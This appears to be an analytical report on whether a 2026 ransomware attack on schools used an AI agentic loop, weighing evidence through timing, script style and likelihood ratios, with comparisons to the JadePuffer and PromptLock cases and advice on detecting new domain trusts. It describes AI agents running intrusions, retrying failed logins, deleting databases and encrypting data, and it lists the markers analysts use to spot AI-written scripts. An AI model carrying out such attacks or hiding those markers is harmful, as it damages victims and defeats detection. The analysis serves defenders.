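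A file that contains a command's output is weak evidence of AI, and one that contains only a word such as "done" is somewhat better. A person can often skip checking that a command worked, because the next step will fail if it did not, and an experienced administrator will usually recognise why.

An explicit confirmation is more useful to a model in an agentic loop, because the model has only the text each command returns, and many Windows commands print nothing when they succeed. An empty result could mean success, a lost connection or a command that never ran. If a file appears only after the step has worked, the model can confirm success by checking for that file with its next command.

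Administrators also leave similar files. A script that installs software on hundreds of machines may write a marker file so that it does not run twice on the same one. Scheduled tasks often run without a visible window, so administrators commonly have them write results to disk. A ransomware affiliate who learned from administrators' scripts could easily have picked up the habit.

However, an intruder also has a reason to avoid creating extra files, because security software could notice them and investigators could recover them later. Somebody working by hand would be spending time creating evidence against themselves for a fairly small benefit. That makes the files more surprising in a break-in than in routine maintenance, although ransomware crews are often careless about traces because the encryption will reveal the attack anyway.

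### Labelled output and numbered revisions

Language models tend to label output because much of the code they learned from does. Tutorials and shared scripts print headings and status messages so that other people can follow them. Labels also help when one command returns results from several machines in a single block of text, because a model reading the block without them could mistake one machine's results for another's.

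The sample scripts in eblack's guide show how ordinary this style is. One prints a title naming the backup server, then labelled counts of successful and failed jobs. Another puts "PASS" or "FAIL" before each password it checks. The output of a similar script in the schools' logs would count as self-labelled in Baciu's sense.

The guide is imperfect evidence of what people do unaided, because it dates from April 2026 and a reader can't tell whether a model helped to write the scripts. Older code would be a better comparison. But people labelled output long before language models existed, and anyone who writes a script for colleagues has reason to do it.

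The stronger argument for a model is that labels take a person effort and bring little benefit. Someone who types a command for immediate use knows what they asked for and will probably never run that command again, so they have little reason to spend time adding a label. A model can add one with almost no effort. Labels are therefore better evidence in a command that made sense only on one of the schools' machines than in a general script that the attacker could have used against many victims.

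Numbered revisions could come from working with a model, but people numbered file versions long before chatbots, and programmers who don't use version control still do. Chatbots often return a complete new script each time a user reports a problem, and the user may save each one under the next number to keep track. An automated agent may do the same to avoid overwriting a file that partly works.

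These revisions weaken the case for an ordinary script, because such a script does not normally improve its own code. If the revisions date from the intrusion, a person or a model was rewriting the script during the attack. If the affiliate brought all the versions into the intrusion, they show only that somebody had once improved a tool, perhaps for another victim. The files' creation times might show when the revisions were made, though copying a file can change them. References in the scripts to the schools' own machines would be more reliable.

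Differences between successive versions might be better evidence about the author than the numbers are. A person fixing a fault tends to change only the faulty lines, while a model that rewrites the whole script may also reword messages, rename variables or reorder steps that were working. Some tools make a model edit only selected lines, so small changes would not rule out a model. Large changes unrelated to the fault would be harder to explain as one person's hurried repair.

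### How analysts recognise AI-written scripts

Baciu's list resembles the signs other analysts look for. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. Kaye looks for comments that describe each function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. In her view, a malware author would not normally write such comments, although they are good practice in legitimate software.

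Kaye also mentions log messages with a uniform structure and the spelling and grammar of a professional product. These traits most closely match the self-labelled output at the schools. Analysts expect attackers to write hastily, so both traits are unusual signs of care.

How many of these signs survive depends on what investigators recover. Compiling a program, which turns its source code into machine instructions, removes the comments, but log messages can remain because the program uses them when it runs. The schools' attacker mostly used PowerShell and other text commands, which do not lose comments to compilation, but a single command is short and seldom has any. One line gives an analyst much less evidence of style than a whole script.

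Kaye says that not every piece of code with these features comes from a model, and that to her knowledge she has not taken apart malware written entirely by AI in her current job. Her list is therefore based on scripts that looked AI-written. Analysts seldom learn whether such judgements are right, because criminals do not usually confirm how they wrote their code.

She also says that example code from the internet still turns up in malware, often with placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass" left in place. An attacker may have copied it by hand, as attackers did before language models, or a model may have supplied it, and the text can be the same either way. This problem applies directly to the Veeam call.

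Even a fairly good checklist can mislead when AI-written scripts are uncommon. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 malicious scripts, models wrote 100. A checklist that flags 90% of the AI-written scripts and 5% of the human ones would flag 90 AI-written scripts and 45 human ones, so a third of the flagged scripts would be human work. If models had written half of the 1,000, the same checklist would flag 450 AI-written scripts and 25 human ones, and only one flag in 19 would be wrong.

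A flagged script is more likely to be AI-written now than a few years ago, because criminals use AI more. But people who read AI-written code all day may start to copy its style, and more of the public scripts that attackers borrow now come from models. An affiliate's toolkit could therefore contain labels and tidy messages even if the affiliate never used a model.

### Who wrote the commands and who ran them

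The signs are more persuasive together than separately. A person might use an outdated Veeam script, leave marker files, label output or number their drafts. Someone working by hand in a hostile network is less likely to do all four, because three of them take extra effort and bring little immediate benefit. A model readily produces all four. A full rewrite also arrived as quickly as a small edit, and this evidence combined makes it probable that a model wrote at least some of the commands.

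The signs are not entirely separate, though, because marker files, labels and version numbers all come from the habit of writing scripts for repeated use, and one tidy administrator's toolkit could contain all three. The case that a model wrote the commands would be much weaker if Bitdefender found the same text in an intrusion from before chatbots were common, and stronger if the tidy commands were clearly written for these schools.

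Even if a model certainly wrote a command, the text does not show how the command reached the machine. An affiliate could have asked a chatbot for a set of scripts weeks before the break-in and then run them by hand. The logs would still contain the labels and confirmation files, even though no model took part in the attack itself.

Text that responds to events inside the network would narrow this down. If a revised script had a model's style and fixed an error that first appeared on a school server an hour earlier, somebody was probably using a model during the intrusion, either through a loop or by copying and pasting.

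Mistakes in how a model's answers were handled might reveal more about the automation than the answers themselves. Chatbots often surround code with formatting marks or add a sentence of explanation. A person pasting a command will usually leave those out, but a badly written program may send them to the target as part of the command. A log with several such failures, each followed by a corrected command, would suggest that software was passing the text along. The Veeam error doesn't help settle this, because a person who trusted a chatbot's answer would have sent the same wrong port and login as an automated loop.

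## Joining the school networks, and the division of work between person and model

Bitdefender's clearest example of a person and a model sharing the work is from 19 September, the last day of the attack, when the attacker joined three of the schools' Active Directory domains. Bitdefender is unusually cautious about what this example proves.

### What a domain trust does

Machines in a domain normally accept only that domain's accounts, and a trust lets accounts from another domain log on too. Two organisations that merge might set one up so staff can use both networks with a single account. Baciu describes setting up a trust as mechanical work in which the steps must be done in the right order. Both sides need the right settings, names have to resolve between the domains, and one wrong detail makes the setup fail.

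A two-way trust is set up in both domains, with a shared secret that they use to authenticate each other. The servers in each domain must also be able to look up the servers in the other, which often means changing the name service on both sides. If that lookup fails, the trust fails too. Clocks that differ by more than a few minutes can also stop people logging on.

A working trust lets a domain recognise an outside account but gives that account little access until an administrator there grants it rights. This is why the attacker, as Coker reports, also pushed the backdoor account's access across the estate.

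Creating both halves of a trust normally requires administrator rights in both domains, so the attacker probably already had powerful credentials for all three domains and could have attacked each one separately. The trusts would have made this easier, because one backdoor account could then work in all of them.

### What the attacker did on 19 September

Joining the domains and spreading the account's access took about three hours. After building the trusts, the attacker ran diagnostic probes and restarted the service that maintains the secure channel. Domains use this protected connection to check each other's logons. Restarting the service makes Windows look for the other domain's servers again and set up a new connection. Administrators often try this when a trust exists but doesn't work, so at least one trust probably failed at first.

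Baciu thinks this work suits a model because it is repetitive configuration "where the fix comes from reading an error and trying again", but calls this view "interpretation and not a finding".

Some of the coverage omits that caution. Ladner writes that the use of AI for repeated access to the different domains was clearly recognisable. Coker, paraphrasing Baciu, writes that a human read the error, which is the task Baciu thinks the model was doing. In the original sentence, Baciu does not specify who read it.

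### How a person would have done it

An attacker who has a model might use it for a task that suits it, but the task's suitability isn't evidence that this attacker did. The same task also suits a competent Windows administrator. Someone who creates a trust and finds that it doesn't work will ordinarily run probes, read the errors, change a setting, restart the service and try again.

A less skilled person could have followed a written guide. Guides to setting up trusts usually include checks before and after, so someone following one might run several probes even if nothing had gone wrong. They would have more trouble with an error the guide did not cover.

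The three-hour duration also doesn't make it more likely that a model did the work. Linking every pair among three domains takes three two-way trusts, while linking only the backdoor account's domain to each of the others takes two. That leaves 60 to 90 minutes for each trust, including the time spent granting access. An experienced administrator could do that by hand, and an automated loop could probably have finished much sooner unless it failed many times or had to wait for a person.

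The choice of technique isn't a sign of AI either. *Domain or Tenant Policy Modification*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists adding a domain trust as a way to gain privileges or evade defences. Patzke (2019) published a detection rule for new trusts, *A New Trust Was Created To A Domain*, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, so defenders already treated new trusts as suspicious when any attacker would have been a person or a conventional program.

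A conventional program can also read results and adjust. ZeroFox, a security company, describes an attacker's control panel for exploring Active Directory that looked as if AI was running it. The panel collected the results of finished tasks, chose the next action from a predefined set, sent it out and reassessed when new results arrived. Reportedly, no language model chose the actions. The attacker did use AI agents, but to develop tools for getting past security software.

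That panel explored networks, which is a different task from building trusts. But trusts tend to fail for a fairly small number of reasons, and a programmer could prepare a response to each common one. A program that looped through these responses would leave probes and retries in the logs much like those at the schools.

If the attacker corrected an unusual fault specific to the schools' networks, a fixed procedure or a predefined set of actions would be a much less likely explanation. A skilled person would still be a good explanation, so investigators would also need to know the delays between attempts. If large corrections came as quickly as small ones, as Baciu reports for the retries, the trust episode would be better evidence of a model.

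### Detecting a new trust

Defenders can detect a new trust without knowing who or what created it. Baciu points out that new trusts are rare and that alerting on them takes little effort. Microsoft's *4706(S): A new trust was created to a domain* describes the log entry that Windows generates for each new trust. The entry appears only on domain controllers, the servers that run a domain, so an organisation can watch for it without collecting logs from every classroom computer.

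Patzke's rule triggers whenever event 4706 appears. The only false alarm it lists is a legitimate extension of the domain structure. A school's IT staff should know about such an extension in advance, which makes this sign of an intrusion easier to check than most.

Other logs can serve as a backup. MITRE's *Detection of Trust Relationship Modifications in Domain or Tenant Policies* (2025) also recommends watching for changes to the directory objects that hold a trust's settings and for launches of the programs administrators use to manage trusts.

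The attacker encrypted the machines on the same day, and 19 September was a Saturday, when few schools have IT staff at work. For anyone to act in time, the alert would have had to reach someone on call, or an outside monitoring service with authority to disable accounts. Copying the log entries to a separate system as they appear would also help, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete the originals.

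Ladner adds that an AI's repeated attempts are "loud", meaning they produce a lot of conspicuous activity and are easy to detect. Repeated failures are loud whether an AI or a person makes them. The noise did not stop the attack on the schools. A single alert for a new trust is also easier to act on than a stream of failed commands that somebody has to recognise as unusual.

### The case for a person choosing the goals

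In Woollacott's summary of Bitdefender's view, a person picked the objectives and an AI agent did the repetitive work. The direct evidence for this split is that the attacker paused longer before new tasks than before retries.

The attacker's larger decisions, such as targeting the backups first and stealing financial files, also look like a person's because they made the schools easier to extort. The final stage fell on a weekend, when a person planning the attack would expect the fewest staff, but two days in seven are weekend days, so the timing may be a coincidence.

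But this is a conventional plan for a ransomware attack, and a model could have proposed most of it. Campus Technology reports that in the JadePuffer attack, people chose the target and set up the infrastructure, and the AI could then carry out much of the operation. So sensible goals inside the schools' network are weaker evidence that a person chose them than they would have been a few years ago.

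A person presumably still arranged to use 3AM's encryptor and decided to attack, but how much that person did once the intrusion had begun is less certain. They might have typed the simple commands, or only named each task and left an agent to complete it. An agent that stopped for approval between tasks would also produce long gaps before new tasks and short gaps before retries.

The order of events on 13 September suggests another possibility, that a person worked unaided until they got stuck and then asked a chatbot for help. The simple commands came first, minutes apart, and the quick retries began after a command had failed. This would still be a hybrid operation, but the person would have done the routine work and used the model for the difficult part, nearly the reverse of Bitdefender's description. They would have turned to the model because they didn't know how to proceed, rather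 than to save themselves repetitive work.

### Why the split might make economic sense

Bitdefender's researchers, as Coker quotes them, call this division of work pragmatic and think it "makes economic sense for attackers". Since they also think the affiliate already had the necessary skill and money, the main benefit would be saved time. An affiliate who can leave a model to fix errors has more time to make decisions or attack another victim.

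Using a model for the known retries would have saved very little time. The nine retries took 40 to 101 seconds each, or 6 to 15 minutes in total, and the intrusion lasted at least nine days. If a person was copying text to and from a chatbot, they also had to stay at the keyboard throughout the retries. The saving would be substantial only if a model also handled much of the three hours spent joining the domains, and Baciu labels that part of the account as interpretation.

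The argument is stronger as a claim about attackers in general. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published the day after Bitdefender's report, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries. An affiliate who could divide their attention that way would gain much more than one who saved 15 minutes at a single school.

Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* gives a different example of work that a model makes easy. Its investigators found a broad set of attack scripts, many containing the victim's own machine names, addresses and even passwords. They wondered why an attacker who wanted money would create so many customised scripts after reaching the objective by other means. Using a model makes this less puzzling, because extra scripts then take the attacker almost no effort. But the investigators used those scripts to work out the extent and timeline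 of the attack. The extra work can therefore hurt an attacker if it leaves more evidence or sets off more alerts.

Attackers also have a business reason to keep a person involved. In *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, ZeroFox judges that the malicious code autonomous agents currently produce is unreliable and likely to generate extortion demands that don't work. A criminal who depends on being paid would want to check both the code and the demands. This division of work could change quickly as models improve.

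### The forecast for 2027

Bitdefender predicts that hybrid attacks will become more common in 2027, which could happen even if the person who attacked the schools used no AI. Ladner presents the attack as proof that AI agents are joining organised ransomware crime, but that claim relies on a disputed interpretation of one case.

There are better reasons to expect an increase. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises defenders on attackers who already use ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks, which are designed to test an organisation's security. An affiliate who uses one does not have to build an agentic loop. When ZeroFox wrote about JadePuffer, it had not yet seen packaged toolkits for agentic attacks on sale, but it thought AI agents were very likely to reshape the work of ransomware affiliates within six to 12 months.

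Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, reports a British warning from the same week that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. That warning has only limited relevance here, because the school attack involved little custom malware and Bitdefender's forecast is about how attackers divide the work during a break-in. Both forecasts could be right, but one coming true would not confirm the other.

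Bitdefender's forecast will be hard to check because it gives no number. The company knows of only one such case of its own in Europe, so a second would already be an increase. More reports in 2027 might also only mean that investigators had started looking for regular delays and labelled output. A fair comparison would apply the same criteria to ransomware cases from both years and count the share that met them. This would still miss attackers who consult a chatbot in another window and leave few signs in the victim's logs.

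## How strong the evidence is when the signs are taken together

Baciu concedes that Bitdefender, which never had access to the attacker's machine, cannot say which model the attacker used, where it ran or whether a person was copying text to and from it. Bitdefender inferred from the schools' logs that the attacker used a model at all, so that is uncertain too. Readers have to judge it first, because the other questions depend on it.

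The delays, the text of the commands and the work on the domain trusts each have several possible causes. Weighing them together helps because an explanation that easily fits one may fit another poorly.

### Four explanations

Four explanations are plausible enough to compare:

- A closed agentic loop, perhaps with a person choosing the tasks.
- A person using a chatbot and pasting text in both directions.
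- A person with prepared scripts, including alternatives for commands that fail.
- Ordinary automation, which retries by fixed rules without a model.

The possibility that a person read each error and then typed every new command from scratch fits the delays too badly to be worth including.

| Explanation | Delays between retries | Text of the commands | Joining the domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed agentic loop | Good fit, but something else must explain why no retry took under 40 seconds | Good fit | Good fit, though three hours is slow |
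| Person using a chatbot | Good fit, including the 40-second minimum | Good fit | Good fit |
| Person with prepared scripts | Good fit for the switch to wmic, poor fit if most retries corrected new errors | Fair fit, better if the scripts were old or a model had written them | Good fit unless the fault was unusual |
| Ordinary automation | Good fit for the retries, poor fit for the slow commands before them | Fair fit for labels and confirmation files, poor fit for revisions made during the attack | Fair fit for common faults only |

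The chatbot explanation has the fewest weak points, but whether it is the most probable also depends on how common each way of working was among ransomware affiliates in September 2026.

The textual signs help to decide whether a model wrote any of the commands, but they barely distinguish a loop from a chatbot. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a model gets the Veeam port and login wrong in 30% of attempts. The error is equally probable whether software or a person sends the command on, so the ratio between a loop and a chatbot is 1, and the error doesn't help to choose between them. If a person without a model makes the same mistake in 15% of attempts, the ratio is 2 when either a loop or a chatbot is compared with an unaided person.

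The other signs only slightly change how likely a loop is compared with a chatbot. Confirmation files are more useful in a loop, while the numbered revisions and the delays point a little towards a chatbot. Overall, the evidence barely favours either one.

Corrections that respond to a specific fault would be strong evidence against both prepared scripts and ordinary automation. The security company Trend Micro makes this argument about JadePuffer, an attack that another company, Sysdig, attributed to an AI agent. When a login failed, the agent traced the fault to a malformed password hash, deleted the account and rebuilt it correctly. Trend Micro thinks that neither a fixed script nor a person with a checklist would keep rewriting its approach like this. The three retries that Baciu times individually are less distinctive, and a checklist could easily have covered them all.

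Prepared scripts also fit what is known about other 3AM attackers. According to Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist*, the fake help-desk calls in an earlier 3AM attack followed a method already associated with the group Storm-1811. Attackers who borrow a whole method from another group may well borrow its commands too. But the borrowed method was for getting into a network, and a different affiliate may have attacked the schools.

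### A worked example

Likelihood ratios also make it possible to combine the signs. The calculation starts with the odds that a model wrote at least some of the commands, judged before looking at the signs, and multiplies them by the ratio for each sign:

*new odds = starting odds × timing ratio × Veeam ratio × style ratio*

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these ratios. The starting odds of 1 to 4 assume that an AI model wrote some of the commands in 20% of ransomware intrusions.

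The timing gets a ratio of 4, which would be right if delays like these appeared in, say, 40% of intrusions where a model wrote commands and 10% of the others. The Veeam error and the script style (the confirmation files, labelled output and numbered revisions) each get a ratio of 2.

If the three signs are independent, the odds are 1/4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If the Veeam error and the script style have a common cause, it is safer to count them as one sign with a ratio of 2. The odds are then 1/4 × 4 × 2 = 2, and the probability falls to 67%. A reader who also lowers the ratio for the timing from 4 to 2 gets odds of 1/4 × 2 × 2 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

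None of these steps depends on a new fact about the schools. Two modest changes in judgement are enough to turn a fairly confident conclusion into an even bet. The starting odds matter about as much:

| Starting odds | All signs independent | Textual signs counted as one | Timing ratio halved as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 (10%) | 64% | 47% | 31% |
| 1 to 4 (20%) | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 94% | 89% | 80% |

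In every row, the evidence makes AI use more likely than it was at the start, multiplying the odds by at least four. A reader can therefore accept that Bitdefender found real evidence and still doubt its conclusion.

These percentages cover every way of using a model, including a chatbot that wrote scripts for the affiliate weeks earlier, so the probability of a closed loop must be lower. If the probability that a model was used is 80% and a loop accounts for half of that, the probability of a loop is 40%, which means there probably wasn't one. A loop would have to account for more than 62.5% of the 80% to be more likely than not. If the probability of a model is 67%, a loop would have to account for more than about three quarters of it, and if the probability is 50%, a loop can't be more likely than not.

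### Why the signs may not be independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent of each other once we know whether a model was used. The Veeam error and the script style may not be independent in this way.

Suppose each of these two signs appears in 40% of intrusions that use an AI model and 20% of those that don't, a ratio of 2. If the signs occur independently, both appear in 16% of intrusions with a model (40% of 40%) and 4% of those without, so the pair has a ratio of 4. If they always occur together, both appear in 40% and 20%, and the ratio is still 2, which is why the two signs are counted once.

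Counting the two signs as one can still overstate the evidence for a model. Without a model, the signs might always appear together because they come from the same old toolkit, while a model might produce each independently. The pair would then appear in 16% of intrusions with a model and 20% of those without, a ratio of 0.8. Finding both signs would be slight evidence against a model, although either one alone would be evidence for it. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the strength of the combined evidence depends heavily on whether the faulty Veeam call came from the same set of scripts as the tidy output.

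A toolkit could also link the timing to the text. An affiliate with a folder of neat, numbered scripts can switch tools within seconds, so once an investigator has seen such scripts, quick retries are less surprising even without a model. This is a good reason to halve the timing ratio, even if Bitdefender measured the delays accurately.

Choosing the signs after seeing the logs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an analyst could notice any of 20 unusual features, and each appears independently in 10% of intrusions by people working without AI. One such intrusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing four particular features named in advance, but about a 13% chance of showing at least four of the 20. If the analyst then listed only the features that turned up, the case for AI use would look strong even though the attacker had used none.

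Baciu's list of signs is probably not very arbitrary. Baciu calls the textual signs "the usual tells", which implies that analysts already knew them, and Kaye's separate list of the marks of AI-written malware overlaps with Baciu's. The choice of timing as a sign could more easily be arbitrary, because comparing the size of a change with the delay before it is less standard, and an analyst could have compared many other things.

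A complete calculation would also include evidence against the use of a model, and the unchanged re-run may be an example. After reading an error message, a model will often change something, whereas a person may try the same command again in case the fault was temporary. Models do repeat commands, so the ratio would be only a little below 1, but several items like this could cancel out one of the signs in favour.

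### How common AI use was in late 2026

Surveys of ransomware victims suggest that starting odds of 1 to 4 are much too low. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes an October 2026 survey in which 84% of victims said the attackers had exploited AI. The figure is a share of victims, not of attacks as the headline says, and it is based on what the victims believed.

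*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports a similar survey by the security company Proofpoint. Of the organisations that ransomware had hit, 65% said AI made the attack more effective, by helping criminals write convincing phishing emails, impersonate people and steal credentials. Asked why the attack got past existing controls, 40% said the first message looked so legitimate that the employee suspected nothing.

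A victim who receives a well-written email can't easily tell whether a model or a fluent person wrote it. The larger problem is that these answers mostly concern how attackers get in, while Bitdefender's evidence concerns what the attacker did afterwards. Nobody has established how the attacker entered the schools' network. Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, told Palmer that AI had not fundamentally changed ransomware but had improved the attacks that lead to it. If that is right, attackers could use AI in most ransomware cases while people still typed most of the commands inside the network.

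Companies that investigate break-ins are better placed to see that later stage. Sophos' yearly report on active attackers, *Nowhere, man* (2026), plays down the effect of AI and finds no "sea change for practical defense". Attackers could still be using models often, since the same defences may work whoever writes the commands. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) covers a more urgent warning from Palo Alto Networks on 2 December. Its researchers think security teams will have to reorganise to handle the workload. But the headline attributes the rising demand to critical software flaws as well as agentic attacks, so we can't tell from it how many attacks involved an agent.

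There is also direct proof that some attackers use such tools. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected from attackers' own machines, which were running AI applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs are much better evidence of AI use than anything from the schools, but they can't be used to estimate what share of attackers use AI, because attackers who don't use it leave no prompts to collect.

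A starting probability between 20% and 50% seems reasonable for the claim that a model wrote at least some of the commands in a ransomware intrusion in September 2026. This range is a judgement, as no survey has measured it. Asking a chatbot about an error that is hard to fix takes little effort and is now common in IT work, and there is little reason to think criminals are slower to adopt the habit. But an experienced affiliate with a working toolkit has less need for help.

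The figure for a closed loop should be lower, because a loop takes more work to set up. ZeroFox argues that an agent running on stolen or rented access to commercial models can now replace expertise that attackers used to need in-house or from human affiliates. That would help newcomers most, but Bitdefender thinks this affiliate already had the necessary skill. ZeroFox's argument is therefore a weaker reason to expect a loop at the schools than in an attack by a beginner.

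A starting figure near 50% must also fit Bitdefender's statement that it had never investigated such a case before. If half of all ransomware intrusions involved a model and 40% of those left signs like these, one intrusion in five would show them, and a company that handles many intrusions should have seen several. Models may have written commands less often than that, their use may rarely leave such clear signs, or Bitdefender may only recently have started looking for them. The last explanation seems quite likely, and it would mean that the company's older cases could contain the same pattern.

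### One company and one case

Bitdefender has an interest in the subject of AI attacks as well as in selling protection to schools. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, summarises a Bitdefender study published by August. In that study, 59% of organisations had experienced AI-assisted social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access) in the past year. Bitdefender also published research on APT36 and SilkParasite, so the school case is at least its fourth item on AI attacks in 2026.

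This interest could affect the analysis even if the analysts are honest. Analysts who have spent months on AI attacks will recognise a real one sooner, but they will also be quicker to attribute a tidy script to a model. A company is also more likely to publish a 56-minute read about an intrusion that might involve AI than about one that looks routine. Published cases are therefore likely to include a disproportionate share of those in which an ordinary attacker looked like a machine by chance.

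Several things make Baciu's account more credible. Baciu says that nothing in the toolkit is novel, labels the reading of the domain work as interpretation and volunteers that a person may have been pasting text. That last admission weakens the most newsworthy part of the story, so a company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to make it. Baciu also credits two colleagues, Adrian Schipor and Martin Zugec, with contributions to the research, so at least three people at Bitdefender worked on it, but they had the same logs and the same employer, which makes their involvement a much weaker check than a review by someone outside the company.

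No outside analyst appears to have confirmed or disputed the AI claim by early December 2026. This doesn't mean that experts agree, since few researchers would spend time on a case they cannot examine. Without the logs, an outsider can test Bitdefender's reasoning but not its description of the commands.

A useful precedent is PromptLock, which the security company ESET described in August 2025 as ransomware that used an OpenAI model to generate scripts during an attack. Academics at New York University soon told ESET that they had built it as a research prototype, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. ESET was right about the model, since the program contained the prompts, but ESET could not tell from the program alone who had made it or why.

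The schools' case has the opposite weakness, because a criminal certainly attacked the schools but Bitdefender has no prompts to prove that a model helped. The precedent is therefore a reason for caution about how much one company can infer from its own sample, but it gives no particular reason to think that Bitdefender is wrong. Any correction is likely to come from the people who made the program, as it did when the academics explained theirs, but the criminals behind the school attack have no reason to explain themselves.

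By contrast, Northwave's investigators found reports on a system their attacker had used, and Claude appeared to have written them. They also noticed tailored scripts and unusual speed, but these only supported the main evidence, whereas the claim that AI was used in the schools attack depends entirely on similar clues.

### How the headlines compare with the evidence

Bitdefender's subtitle calls the case "A Hybrid AI Ransomware Attack, Part Human, Part Agentic Loop". In the opening summary, Baciu writes more cautiously that parts of the operation "behave like" such a loop. The difference matters because a person using a chatbot can also produce loop-like behaviour.

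The same gap between headline and text appears in some of the news coverage:

| Account | Headline | Wording elsewhere in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Baciu | "Part Human, Part Agentic Loop" | Parts "behave like an agentic loop" |
| Ahmed | "Suspected AI-Assisted Attack" | "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting" |
| Ofonagoro | "AI-assisted Ransomware Attack" | "signs of possible AI use" |
| Coker | "Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics" | Parts "behaved like an AI agent" |
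| Woollacott | "'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities" | "AI-automated attacks" |
| Ladner | Criminal teamwork between people and machines (in German) | The attack proves that AI agents are joining ransomware crime |

Ahmed's wording is closest to the evidence. In everyday use, "AI-assisted" covers both a loop and a chatbot, so it means only that a model helped. "Suspected" fits a probability that reasonable readers could put at 50% or at 80%. Ofonagoro's headline uses "AI-assisted" without "suspected", and many people will see only the headline.

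"AI-assisted" can also mislead anyone who compares these headlines with Bitdefender's categories, where it refers to how people built their tools. The journalists probably meant it in the ordinary sense, and in that sense it describes the case better than "hybrid" does.

The term "AI-automated" in Woollacott's summary line is harder to defend. It implies that software ran the model's commands without a person in between, which is the least supported part of the claim. The article also says that the attackers "rely heavily on AI", but nobody outside the attack knows how heavily. Further down, Woollacott describes the division of work more carefully, using "it appears".

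Ladner claims proof at the start of the article but later lists the signs under a heading that calls them "Indizien", German for circumstantial evidence, which is a fair description.

Some of the overstatement started with Bitdefender. Baciu concludes that "an AI-enabled attack does not have to be novel or creative to work", and the researchers Coker quotes say the attack shows "that the hybrid approach works". Both statements treat AI use as settled, although Baciu elsewhere presents it as an inference from behaviour. A journalist who relied on them could report the hybrid attack as fact without misquoting anyone.

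## JadePuffer, the attack described as run by AI from start to finish

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the attacker. The claim is bolder than Bitdefender's and was published four months earlier, on 1 July.

Like Bitdefender, Sysdig had only the traces left on the victim's side and never saw the instructions given to the model. But it captured the text of the attacker's code, including comments in plain English, so its evidence of AI use is much stronger than the evidence from the schools attack. The claim that AI did everything is harder to defend. Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, has told a reporter that a person did important parts of the work.

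### What the attacker did

In late June 2026 the attacker broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications that use language models. Older versions of Langflow have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. More than a year earlier, the US cybersecurity agency had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

The attacker used this flaw to run pieces of Python code, called payloads, on the server. The payloads searched it for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for AI and cloud services, copied Langflow's own database and tried default passwords on neighbouring systems.

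The main target was a separate server running a MySQL database and Nacos, Alibaba software that stores the settings a company's programs need to find and connect to each other. The attacker logged in to the database with full privileges, added an administrator account to Nacos, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

JadePuffer's techniques were old, as were those used against the schools. The attack on Nacos used a login bypass from 2021 and a default signing key that has been public since 2020.

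Clark mentions text "planted" for the attacker to find and a "jail", a term for an isolated environment that contains an intruder, but doesn't call the Langflow server a decoy. If Sysdig was running the server as a trap, that would explain why its records are so complete. Sysdig's account of the damage on the database server, however, relies on payloads it captured on the Langflow server, and the figure of 1,342 also appears in the attacker's ransom note.

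### Checking the three figures

Sysdig's best-known figure is 31 seconds, the time the attacker took to correct a failed login. Clark gives the time of each step:

| Time (UTC) | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Creates an administrator account in Nacos | |
| 19:34:36 | Tries to log in and fails | 12 s |
| 19:34:48 | Tries a default login and prepares a simpler password | 12 s |
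| 19:35:07 | Deletes the account and rebuilds it by another method | 19 s |
| 19:35:18 | Logs in successfully | 11 s |

The fix was sent 31 seconds after the failed login, and the login worked 11 seconds after that, so Campus Technology was slightly wrong to report that the AI had completed its task within 31 seconds. The whole sequence took 54 seconds.

Clark argues that the attacker correctly diagnosed the fault. The first payload started a second program to try to create a hash, the scrambled form in which software stores a password. If that program couldn't find the library it needed, the stored hash would have been blank. The fix loaded the library directly and printed its version number, which makes sense only if the attacker suspected the library. But the fix also changed the password, so the successful login doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

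The speed is still hard to explain without a model. Someone typing 40 words a minute would enter about 100 characters in 31 seconds, and the part of the fix that Clark prints is more than 400 characters long. A person could have pasted in a prepared script, but the script would have had to be written for this particular fault.

Copying text to and from a chatbot would also have been difficult at this pace. In each gap of 11 to 19 seconds, the person would have had to copy the result, wait for an answer, then encode and send the new code. Somebody quick might manage that once or twice. In the attack on the schools, by contrast, even the shortest delay left enough time for it.

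The attacker corrected other faults just as specifically. When a storage service replied in a different format from the one requested, the next payload read that format. When a database could not be deleted because another database depended on it, the next payload switched off the check that blocked the deletion, deleted the database and switched the check back on.

The third figure, more than 600 distinct payloads, is hard to interpret because Clark says the attacker ran them in "a compressed window" but does not say how long it was. At 40 seconds each, a person with a chatbot could have sent 600 payloads in 6 hours and 40 minutes. The count would be strong evidence of automation if the payloads all arrived within an hour, but weak evidence if they were spread over several days. It also includes probes and failed attempts, so it does not measure how successful the attack was.

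### Comments that explain the choice of targets

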